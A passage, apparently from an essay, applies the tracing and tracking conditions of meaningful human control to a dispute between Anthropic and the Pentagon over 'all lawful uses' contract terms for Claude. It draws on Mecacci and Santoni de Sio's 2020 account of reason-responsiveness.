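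Tracing is difficult for both sides because each has only part of the knowledge, as SCHUFA and the banks did. Anthropic's engineers know how Claude tends to fail, and a commander knows the operation. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the commander would be answerable for a system he might not understand, unless he learned enough from the Pentagon's own testing. Anthropic's limit avoids that problem only for Claude, because if the Pentagon buys a different model for the drone, someone still has to understand that model.

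The account fits the Cursor case less well, because it concerns how a system behaves and OpenAI's decision was about a contract. Tracing the decision to OpenAI would still be easy, since the company publicly took responsibility for it and explained it. Developers who needed the models had no evident way to affect the cut-off, however good their reasons.

One criticism of the tracking condition is that it doesn't settle whose reasons count. The Pentagon can say that a weapon should respond to the reasons of its commanders, and Anthropic can say that it should also respond to those of the engineers who know its faults. Each can then claim that its own contract wording provides meaningful human control, so the theory does little to resolve the dispute.

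Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio addressed this gap in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2020), using partly automated cars as their example. They sort reasons by how closely they relate to what the system does, from a driver's immediate intention to the wider norms of a society, so that policymakers can choose which people and which reasons a system should respond to. This works well where a recognised authority can make the choice, as a transport regulator can for cars. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who had that authority. Congress could settle much of the matter by banning either use. Anthropic's clause would then add little, because "all lawful uses" would no longer include the banned use.
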